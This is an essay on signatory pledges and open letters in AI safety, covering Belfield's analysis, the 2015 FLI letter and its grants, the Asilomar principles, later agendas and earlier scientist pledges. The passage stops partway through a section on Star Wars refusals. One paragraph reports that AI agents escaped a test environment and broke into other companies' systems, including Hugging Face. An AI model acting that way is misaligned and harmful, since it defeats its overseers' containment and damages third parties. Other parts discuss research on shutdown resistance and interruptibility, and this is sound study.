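# Collective signatory pledges and the coordination of engineers around AI safety research

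## What a signatory pledge is and how its effects can be judged

A signatory pledge is a public text to which individuals add their names. Researchers and engineers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used such texts since the mid-2010s to press for AI safety, which is work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. They have addressed these texts to governments, universities, one another, and the frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train the most capable models.

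A signatory pledge appeals to engineers who can achieve little alone. An engineer who thinks her company is moving too fast can refuse a project or resign, but a colleague will probably pick up the work, and she will have given up a good job for very little. Several hundred people refusing together would have more effect. Many of her colleagues may want to do that but not know that others do too, or they may know and be waiting for someone else to go first. Signing a shared text is a low-effort way to try to overcome both problems.

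### Four things a signed text can do

The mildest texts only state a belief. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, published an open letter whose signers acknowledged the risk of human extinction from AI, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Other texts make a request. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Both kinds of text are open letters, which don't commit their signers to anything, so someone who signs one and then goes back to work as before has not broken a promise.

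A commitment pledge is a promise about the signers' own conduct. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes one from April 2018. Fifty people promised to boycott all collaboration with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) because they feared that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company.

A conditional pledge takes effect only if a stated condition is met, usually that enough people sign (the signing threshold). A current example is *March to Stop Superintelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. People promise to march in Washington for a treaty against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but the organisers will schedule the march only if they reach 100,000 promises, because they think a small march can send the wrong message. At one count they had 1,056. A forum post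 of May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, proposes a similar pledge for engineers, who would stop work on making models more capable for some months if enough of their peers at all the frontier labs pledged to do the same. The post sought feedback on the idea and did not open a pledge for signature. A pledge can also make the release of signatories' names conditional. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) describes a "social assurance contract", in which signatures stay secret until enough people have signed.

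Real texts mix these functions. The 2015 open letter on research priorities, for example, combined a general call for safe AI with a research agenda listing problems for researchers to work on. The distinction is still useful because the kinds fail differently. Readers can ignore an open letter, and signers can quietly break a commitment pledge years later. A conditional pledge can fail by never reaching its threshold, in which case signers have no obligation to act and nobody is left acting alone.

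### How names could change anything

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reviewed activism by AI researchers and technology workers between 2013 and 2019 and tried to explain why some of it had worked. He found that their influence came from their authority as experts and the scarcity of their labour.

For expert authority he borrowed a concept from political science, the epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share beliefs about cause and effect in their field and want the same policies. Nuclear weapons scientists and strategists played this part in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Earlier research had found that such groups persuade governments more easily when

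- the issue is uncertain and prominent,
- the experts have access to decision-makers,
- good data exist and the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions,
- the policy process is still at an early or technical stage, and
- the experts are more credible and more united than their opponents.

Belfield thought that AI researchers met most of these conditions in 2020. He expected the novelty to wear off and the subject to become more political, which would reduce the opportunity but not end it. He also conceded that the campaign against autonomous weapons, his main example, had put the issue on the international agenda but had not secured a ban.

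The argument from scarce labour rests on bargaining power, which depends on how much each side can harm the other by failing to agree and how well it can withstand harm itself. AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year at the time, a sign that employers could not find enough of them. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around" and advised them to express their views by choosing where they work. Belfield added that companies selling to consumers fear bad publicity more than companies with a few large clients do. He thought workers' position was weakened by weak unions, non-disclosure agreements that silence people even after they leave, and a growing supply of graduates. Estimates of the talent pool then ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, so it was unclear how scarce these workers were.

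This is a useful early statement, but it explains successes after the event, and the two explanations are hard to separate. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's contract to help the Pentagon with machine learning. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. Either explanation fits, because the signatories were both experts and staff whom Google would have struggled to replace. The KAIST boycott separates the explanations a little better, since the boycotters could withhold collaboration but had no jobs at KAIST to quit.

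Events in 2026 further tested the labour argument. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* quotes as calling on the leaders of both companies to "continue to refuse" the same demands. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI still made its own deal with the Pentagon, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. This does not refute Belfield, because bargaining power comes from withholding work, which a letter to management does not do, but it does mean that employees' scarcity alone is not enough to get a request granted.

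The scarcity may not last either. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code, its AI coding tool. If that continues, ordinary engineers could become easier to replace and the few who direct the systems harder to replace. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Belfield's condition about unity also looks less likely to be met. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, 235 companies signed a text defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI signed it later. The two texts do not contradict each other outright, but a government official who read both in the same week would not conclude that the field is united.

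Belfield's two explanations leave out a third way that names can matter, through their effect on the signers' colleagues more than on the people they address. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A hundred engineers can each have private doubts about a military contract while assuming that the other ninety-nine are content. A public list of names corrects the mistake, and everyone can see that everyone else has seen the list. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" gave this as their purpose. They wrote that the Pentagon's attempt to play the companies off against each other "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, likewise said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because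 it "helps establish common knowledge".

Cashman distinguishes two reasons for silence that campaigners tend to blur. People may stay silent because they misjudge what their colleagues think, which an anonymous survey can correct. Or they may know that their colleagues agree but still not want to appear on a list of only twelve names. A survey doesn't help in that case, because they need enough other signatories that an employer cannot easily punish them all.

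### Standing, and the price of a signature

Readers give more weight to signers with standing, which depends on expertise, position, record, and independence from the matter at stake. Employees of frontier labs have plenty of expertise and position. A forum post, *You should come to the AI protest*, urges them to march because they can say something about AI systems that nurses and artists cannot: "I'm building them; and I'm still asking you to slow down." But these employees are not very independent, because they earn their living from the systems. The blogger Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that some opponents dismissed *Pacing the Frontier* as a bid for profit.

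In October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries called on developers to keep AI models with hacking abilities off the internet by default until there are safer ways to connect them, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, but not Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them. LeCun blamed the recent security incidents mainly on engineering mistakes, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. The list of signatories doesn't show that someone of equal standing looked at the text and declined to sign it.

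How much readers can learn about a signer from her signature also depends on what she risks by signing. In an invented example, signing carries no risk, and 60% of worried engineers sign, but so do 30% of their unworried colleagues, because a friend asked or because the list has famous people on it. Since worried engineers are twice as likely to sign, a signature should only double a reader's odds that the signer is worried. If people could lose their jobs for signing, and 10% of the worried still signed but only 1% of the unworried did, each signature would multiply those odds by ten. Economists call a signature of this second kind a costly signal.

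But when signing requires sacrifice, few people sign, and a missing name is almost no evidence of what that person thinks. In the second case, 90% of the worried and 99% of the unworried don't sign. Critics who cite a short list as proof that few people agree have usually ignored this.

Signing a pledge in AI carries real risks, but they vary. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation and said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. *Pacing the Frontier* was probably much safer to sign, at least at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed it. Even so, 267 of its 1,134 signers were listed anonymously in the copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir made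 on July 28 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

### Four questions to put to a campaign

The counterfactual effect of a pledge is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that second outcome, so the effect is much harder to establish than the fact campaigners like to announce, that a company changed course after their letter. Four questions help to estimate the effect.

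If what the signers ask or promise is vague, no one can clearly tell whether the pledge succeeded. Organisers also soften the wording to win more names. Zvi praises *Pacing the Frontier* for doing this well, because people could sign it if they wanted to prepare for a slowdown but did not want one yet. Their signatures therefore show support only for that mild text.

An account of who signed a pledge needs a date as well as a number, since lists grow after publication. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers on July 28 and 1,324 by the time Willison wrote about it on August 2. The account also needs to describe the signers' standing and what they risked.

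Anyone judging what followed a pledge has to fix the period in advance, because otherwise any later event could be counted as an effect. Google's decision on Maven came two months after the letter. A law can take years, and a longer wait gives other causes more time to act.

A change that follows a pledge may have another cause. OpenAI paused some model training in the summer of 2026, after the letter *Pacing the Frontier* was published. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that this incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

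These questions have different answers for the two cases from 2018. The Maven letter made a specific request, its many signers were hard to replace, and Google did what they wanted within weeks. However, the letter was part of a wider revolt inside the company, so it is fair to credit the protest as a whole but not the letter alone. In the KAIST case, Belfield writes that the institute soon "clarified" that it would not work on autonomous weapons. If it had been planning to, the fifty signatures stopped a weapons project; if not, they obtained a public statement, which is still worth something but much less.

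The most direct result of a call for safety research would be grants and new centres whose funders can trace the decision to the letter. Refusals to work show up in cancelled contracts and abandoned collaborations. Changes in company conduct need to be checked again some years later. After Maven, Google published principles ruling out the development of technologies designed to cause harm, yet TechRadar noted that by early 2026 the company was reportedly negotiating over the military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. New laws are the most important result and the hardest to trace to a pledge, because so many other people lobby over them.

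A pledge may also embolden others to speak, but this effect is easy to overestimate. In June 2018, two months after the Maven letter, employees at several other technology companies published letters against work for US immigration agencies. Belfield suggests that these were prompted by the Trump administration's policy of separating migrant families rather than by the Maven letter.

### What each kind of evidence can show

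Records of campaigns give dates, names, requests and decisions. They can show that a letter did not cause a decision, because the decision came first, but they can seldom show that it did. They also favour campaigns that attracted attention, since a letter with forty names and no reply leaves hardly any trace. Belfield chose his cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

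Researchers can use counts, interviews and surveys to establish who signed a pledge and what signatories say they meant by it, but not whether the signatures influenced anyone else. People also tend to describe their own motives favorably. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. This suggests that AI workers are unusually willing to quit, but it doesn't show whether any employer changed its plans when they left.

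Theory can show what people would do under stated assumptions. Cashman's model assumes that being named harms a signer less as the number of signers grows, and uses this to derive when a secret list with a threshold will attract people who would not sign openly. Even if the reasoning is valid, the assumption may be false at a particular company, such as one that dismisses the ten most senior signers and leaves the rest alone.

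Only controlled experiments test cause directly. The experimenter randomly assigns people to see a pledge or not, or to sign under different rules, and compares the groups. The usual weakness is that participants have little at stake. A volunteer who risks a few dollars in an online game, or reads a list of experts and answers a questionnaire, has much less to lose than an engineer deciding whether to sign something her employer will read.

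## Letters that asked for safety research

The best-documented request for AI safety research is an open letter of January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which asked only for more research. Thousands of people signed it, and within six months a grant programme had awarded about $7 million for the kind of work it described. It is therefore the letter of this type most likely to have affected research.

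### The conference and the letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit then run almost entirely by volunteers, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on jobs, law, how and when human-level AI might arrive, and whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, was science or fiction. FLI kept journalists out, and nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without permission.

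The eleven members of the organising committee included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook together, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and all three founders of DeepMind. All eleven signed the letter that came out of the meeting, so some of its most prominent signatories had organised the meeting. The letter also reached people who were not there. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth, and none of them appears in the programme or the group photograph.

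The letter is only a few paragraphs long. It says that AI is progressing steadily and could bring huge benefits, so researchers should learn how to get those benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". It recommends only more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, which it explains to mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not name a funder or an amount of money.

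The detail is in an attached document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, later published as an article. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Oxford, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was FLI's president. Their short-term topics start a long way from runaway machines. They ask which jobs will disappear and in what order, who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes, whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and how privacy should limit what AI systems do with surveillance data. Then they divide the computer science into four problems:

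- **Verification** means proving that a system has certain formal properties.
- **Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't still behave badly. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible could keep dumping out the same dirt and collecting it again.
- **Security** means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control** means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

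The long-term part covers the same four problems for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself, partly because Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what a formal system can prove about systems like itself. Validity now includes getting a machine to learn human values that nobody can write down in full. For security, the document suggests "containers" for systems that might misbehave. For control, it recommends work on systems that won't resist being switched off, since staying on helps a machine complete almost any task.

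Russell and his co-authors knew that many readers thought such machines were far away or impossible. They replied that a non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

### How the list grew

The letter had a little over 70 signers on 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge centre where Belfield works. They included Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, DeepMind's founders and Tom Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* recorded more than 4,000 by 18 January. The Future of Life Institute's report for 2015 gives 8,600, and the counter on its *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) has since reached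 11,251.

The later signers came from a wider range of occupations. When *AI Magazine* printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), it had nearly 7,000 signers, and the editor noted that they described themselves as teachers, filmmakers, artists and health-care professionals as well as computer scientists. The total is therefore very weak evidence of how many AI researchers agreed. The first hundred or so names, which are listed with their positions, are much better evidence.

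### Where the money went

On 15 January Elon Musk, who had also signed, announced that he would give FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme. Applications opened a week later (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*). The call, which Hibbard (2015) forwarded to a mailing list in *Request for proposals*, offered $6 million for work in computer science, public policy, law, ethics, economics, or education and outreach. A first proposal needed only 300 to 1,000 words. About 300 researchers and groups applied, requesting $105 million in total.

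Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that named AI risk a priority in March 2015, added $1,186,000. Only $6 million of Musk's gift was available for this round, and FLI had to spend it evenly over three years, so it was nearly impossible to use it all if any one-year or two-year projects won. Open Philanthropy concluded that, without its grant, the extra promising projects would almost certainly not have won money from this competition.

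FLI announced 37 winning teams on 1 July, but its figures for the total funding differ. The total is $7.1 million in its annual report and $6.5 million in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, while the individual awards listed in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million.

On that list, 32 research projects share about $4.8 million. The largest of them, at $342,727, was Russell's work on "value alignment", or getting machines to pursue what people want. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, the press release for the awards, also picks out

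- Manuela Veloso's project at Carnegie Mellon University on getting AI systems to explain their decisions,
- Heather Roff's study of how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control",
- Michael Webb's study of AI's effects on the economy, and
- Benja Fallenstein's project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests.

Another $1.5 million went to a centre for AI strategy run by Oxford and Cambridge. In *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), Oxford University said it expected the grant to make its Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute working on that subject. The remainder went to four grants for conferences and teaching.

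Seventeen of the 37 lead recipients were among the early signers named in *AI Magazine*, and their awards came to about $4 million, or 59% of the listed total. The press release doesn't mention this overlap. It weakens the signers' standing a little, since some of them could gain from the research they were asking for. It isn't evidence of favouritism, because the field was tiny and Open Philanthropy, which attended the review panel's final meeting, thought the panel had judged proposals on quality.

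### What the grants produced

According to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), the grantees produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or took part in 87 workshops. The best-known paper is probably "Safely Interruptible Agents" by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. A system that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions if people keep interrupting it, and the paper describes a way to make it ignore the interruptions when it learns. This problem is quite close to the control problem in the 2015 document. Another paper, on "logical induction", gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, which is relevant to how a machine could reason about its own successors.

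Other papers are less closely related to safety. One uses hash functions for statistical inference, and another reformulates a standard classification problem. In its summaries, FLI reasonably connects both to formal guarantees and verification, but people also write papers like these for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI.

Open Philanthropy had the same worry. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), it says it had become more concerned about proposals that nominally address safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. It sorted many of the 37 grants by how much difference they seemed to make:

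| Grants | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without this money |
| 6 | Policy and strategy work, some of which would probably have happened anyway |
| 8 | People or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway |
| 2 | A rationality training organisation and its summer programme, both of which Open Philanthropy later funded itself |

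On this reading, about a third of the grants clearly funded additional work. Open Philanthropy had low confidence in these judgements because it had not evaluated the projects in depth. It also wasn't independent of the grant program. Dewey, whose opinions the review relies on, had co-written the 2015 research document and helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. These connections gave Open Philanthropy reasons to be generous, so its doubts deserve more weight than its praise.

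The grants were also small. Many ran for three years at an average of about $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy pointed out that this was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

### The letter, the conference or the donor

FLI's press release credits the letter with prompting Musk to fund the programme. Kumar writes that Musk was moved by how widely AI researchers agreed. Musk himself said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and that he agreed with them, so he was committing the money.

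I would be a convenient story for an organisation that runs letters, though, and Musk had other reasons to give.

When CSER (2015) announced the gift, it noted that he was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre. He had also spoken in the conference session on the intelligence explosion.

The order of events also counts against the idea that the letter prompted Musk's donation. According to a SuperSummary study guide, Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* presents the announcement of the donation as the climax of the conference. The conference ended on 5 January, and FLI published the letter afterwards. If the guide is right, Musk decided to donate before the public could sign the letter, and at most he was persuaded by the agreement he saw among the attendees. A study guide is weak evidence, but other accounts support the same conclusion. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which sent much of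 its research staff, called the donation an outcome of the conference, and FLI's 2015 report lists the letter, the research document and the donation as the conference's three big results.

In the same year, Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist who had helped organise the conference, led a second open letter, on AI and the digital economy. More than 1,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates. The Future of Life Institute reports no grant programme resulting from it. The two letters asked for different things, so the comparison proves little, but it is consistent with a willing donor mattering more than distinguished signatories.

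The letter is more clearly linked to a smaller effect, a change in what the US National Science Foundation (NSF), an agency with no ties to FLI, asked researchers to propose. Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF official contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language like FLI's in an NSF call for research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy also suspected a connection between the letter and a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but had no specific information to support this.

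Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum in *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* that FLI had hoped to seed the idea with its programme so that large government funding agencies would step in, "which hasn't really happened so far".

Most likely, the conference produced both the letter and the gift, and the gift paid for research that mostly would not have had this funding otherwise. The research document still had some influence on how people used the money. MIRI's proposal, for example, cites it and takes up problems it lists. The letter may also have made mainstream academics more comfortable applying, but $6 million would have attracted many of them on its own.

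### Why sceptics could sign

The signatories included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who thought that superintelligent AI could easily kill everyone, and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who argued in a 2016 article that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for training AI, also signed.

Signatories did not have to agree about the danger of AI. Someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still want self-driving cars that worked. The long-term part of the document assumed only that the probability of superintelligence was not zero, which few would dispute, and neither text called for a slowdown. LeCun signed this letter but publicly rejected FLI's 2023 letter. His views on AI risk had changed much less than FLI's request, which was now for a pause in training the most powerful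 systems.

Even so, some people called the agenda "anti-AI", a description that Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest". A stronger claim about risk would have made that charge much harder to rebut, and many of the industry figures whose names made the letter newsworthy would probably not have signed it.

The letter's breadth made it unclear exactly what the signers had agreed to. Three days after Musk's announcement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition against autonomous weapons, welcomed the letter for including its cause. The letter did list such weapons, but people concerned about unemployment or superintelligence could just as accurately say it covered theirs. It asked for "expanded research" on all of these without setting a baseline or a target, so almost any new grant would satisfy the request and no outcome would clearly count as failure.

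This vagueness also affected the grants. Open Philanthropy reported that some applicants did not know what kinds of research were eligible. It also thought that deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 grant titles mentions a deep network. Another reason was that FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Still, a shorter list of priorities might have directed more of the money towards the systems that companies were about to build.

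Breadth can reasonably be defended because nobody knew in 2015 which research would turn out to matter, and Open Philanthropy welcomed the variety for that reason. A broad letter is also a good way to establish that a subject is respectable, though a poor way to decide what to work on first. Later researchers could fill in the detail, and some did. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a much more technical agenda, says that many of its research directions can be seen as approaches to the broader priorities of 2015.

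### Principles chosen by vote

FLI sought something more definite at a January 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to set limits on genetic engineering. About 160 people attended, twice as many as in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

The Asilomar AI Principles are a list of 23 statements on research, ethics and long-term risk. Thousands of people signed them, including Hassabis, LeCun, Bengio, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. One principle is that investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use. Another is that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

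FLI kept a principle only if at least 90% of the attendees agreed. If all 160 had voted, 17 objectors could have removed any statement. A rule like this produces a text that almost everyone can accept, but it removes the statements that would divide the people who have to act on them. The funding principle does not specify an amount or who should pay, so a company could truthfully claim to follow it after hiring one safety researcher.

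The clearest official response came from California, whose legislature passed a resolution in 2018 endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles. The resolution created no duties and no budget. No equivalent of the 2015 awards list connects the principles to particular projects, and the Future of Life Institute used money it already had for the research it funded around that time.

### An agenda that rivals could share

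The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is closer to the 2015 document than to the Asilomar list. It came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark were among its editors, and its contributors included researchers from the US, China and several frontier labs. They are named as contributors to a report rather than signers of a petition, so a name on it shows involvement in the work more than agreement with each sentence.

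The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities divides safety research into three parts. The first is assessing risks, which includes measuring what a system can do and how likely it is to cause harm. The second is building trustworthy systems, and the third is controlling them after release by monitoring them and stepping in when something goes wrong. The parts are meant to back each other up, so that a failure in one doesn't have to lead to disaster.

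The document's most useful idea is that competitors could share research on preventing catastrophes. A company won't help a rival build a better product, but both lose if the rival's system causes a catastrophe. Aircraft makers share information about accidents for a similar reason. The document calls such topics "areas of mutual interest" and includes among them ways of checking that others are keeping to an agreement. This gives Chinese and American researchers something to work on together even when their governments trust each other very little.

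As a list of problems, it is more focused than the 2015 document, because it leaves out most of the questions about jobs and liability and because ten years of progress had made many of the technical problems concrete. But it does not rank the problems to help a funder decide what to drop, and no donor set up a fund to support it. Any effect on research will therefore be hard to separate from that of the many other agendas published around the same time. One of these, a 2025 position paper that urged developers to preserve their ability to read AI models' written reasoning, listed Hinton and three other well-known researchers as "expert endorsers", separately from its authors.

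### Asking for a third of the budget

The International Dialogues on AI Safety took the opposite approach, with few signatories and a specific funding target. Bengio, Russell and two leading Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. The participants called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion. Participants at a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, repeated the request and added a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. Later statements from Venice and Shanghai focused more on international agreements and on keeping AI under human control.

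The signers were highly respected and came from both of the countries that lead in AI, but few of them controlled a frontier lab's budget. To comply, a company that spends $9 billion a year on AI research would have to put $3 billion of it into safety, and a statement by outside scientists gives it no strong reason to do that.

No frontier lab is known to have adopted the target. The closest commitment was OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. OpenAI made that promise three months before the Ditchley meeting, so the statement cannot have caused it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

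A numerical target at least makes this kind of failure visible, which the 2015 letter could not do, but it would still need a definition of safety spending. Companies already pay people to stop their chatbots from insulting customers or giving false answers, and they could count much of that work towards the one-third target. Open Philanthropy found the same problem in grants of $60,000 a year, even though it could read the proposals and progress reports. To check a frontier lab's figure, outsiders would need to see its accounts and agree with the company on which projects count.

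## Promises not to do certain work

Someone who promises to refuse certain work can keep the promise on her own from the day she signs, without persuading a company to open its accounts or a donor to pay. The weakness is that someone else may do the work instead. Two campaigns by scientists, one in the 1970s and one in the 1980s, are old enough to show how much this matters.

### The experiments biologists put off

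In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, which they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a tumour virus when a colleague warned him that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule out a danger to his staff, so he postponed the work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Other laboratories continued their experiments, and by the summer of 1973 one group had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

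Worried colleagues took the matter to the National Academy of Sciences, whose president turned to Berg for advice. The result was a one-page letter with eleven signers in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that their strain did not already carry, and
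- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

They were milder about experiments with other animal DNA, which they said nobody should undertake "lightly". They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee on safety rules, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they had almost no data showing a hazard and that the pause would prevent some worthwhile experiments.

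The signers were restraining themselves as well as others. The letter's examples of what the new technique could do include work by four of them: Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer, David Hogness and Ronald Davis. These four had a stake in the field, so readers had little reason to suspect them of being outsiders trying to hold it back.

Thirty years later, Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the moratorium was "universally observed", despite widespread consternation among scientists. The National Library of Medicine uses the same phrase. Neither account explains how anyone checked, so the claim rests mainly on the word of Berg, who was an organiser. It is plausible, though, because few laboratories could yet do the work and they had to wait only seven months.

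The promised meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AI researchers met in 2017. About 150 scientists attended according to the National Library of Medicine, or 134 according to Time's *Doomsday*. Sixteen journalists also attended and could report the quarrels. The participants decided, with some prominent dissenters, that the research should go ahead under strict rules, and the NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. Riskier experiments required weaker bacteria and stronger physical barriers, up to airlocks and exit showers. At the middle level of biological protection, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

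Unlike the letter, the guidelines could be enforced, because the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw the money. Even so, Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* in 1977 that a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it. Scientific ambition had been the main pressure against the pause in 1974, but by 1977 there was also the prospect of selling a drug.

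The moratorium may not have prevented any harm. Berg says that scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. But the moratorium gave scientists time to write rules while the risks were still unknown, and it probably helped them avoid a restrictive national law. The rules then loosened as evidence came in. These results make it the most successful promise of its kind, at least for the scientists who made it.

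Berg did not think others could easily repeat it. He credited the success to scientists who raised the alarm themselves, against their own interests, before opposition had become entrenched. He doubted the same approach would work on disputes "beset with economic self-interest" or with deep ethical disagreements. His examples were stem cells and genetically modified crops, but the description of economic self-interest fits commercial AI very well.

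### Refusing Star Wars money

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a shield that would make nuclear weapons useless. This led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), commonly known as Star Wars. In 1985 its chief scientist, James Ionson, told university researchers that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to be more generous. Physics Today reported his claim along with a protest from the president of MIT.

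Opponents accepted Ionson's point that professors lent the programme respectability by taking its money, and reasoned that professors could withhold that respectability by refusing. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois drew up a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". Its reasons were that a defence good enough to protect the population was not technically feasible, that a weaker one would speed up the arms race, and that secret research would spread on campuses. The full text appears in Thomsen (2018), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*.

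By 13 May 1986 the organisers had 6,500 signers, 3,700 of them faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. They also had majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The figure they stressed most was the 57% of faculty who had signed in the country's top 20 physics departments, as ranked by the Chronicle of Higher Education. At Princeton, 75% of the physicists and 60% of the mathematicians had signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, by Kogut, one of the organisers, gives a final count of nearly 7,000 signers, including 21 Nobel laureates.

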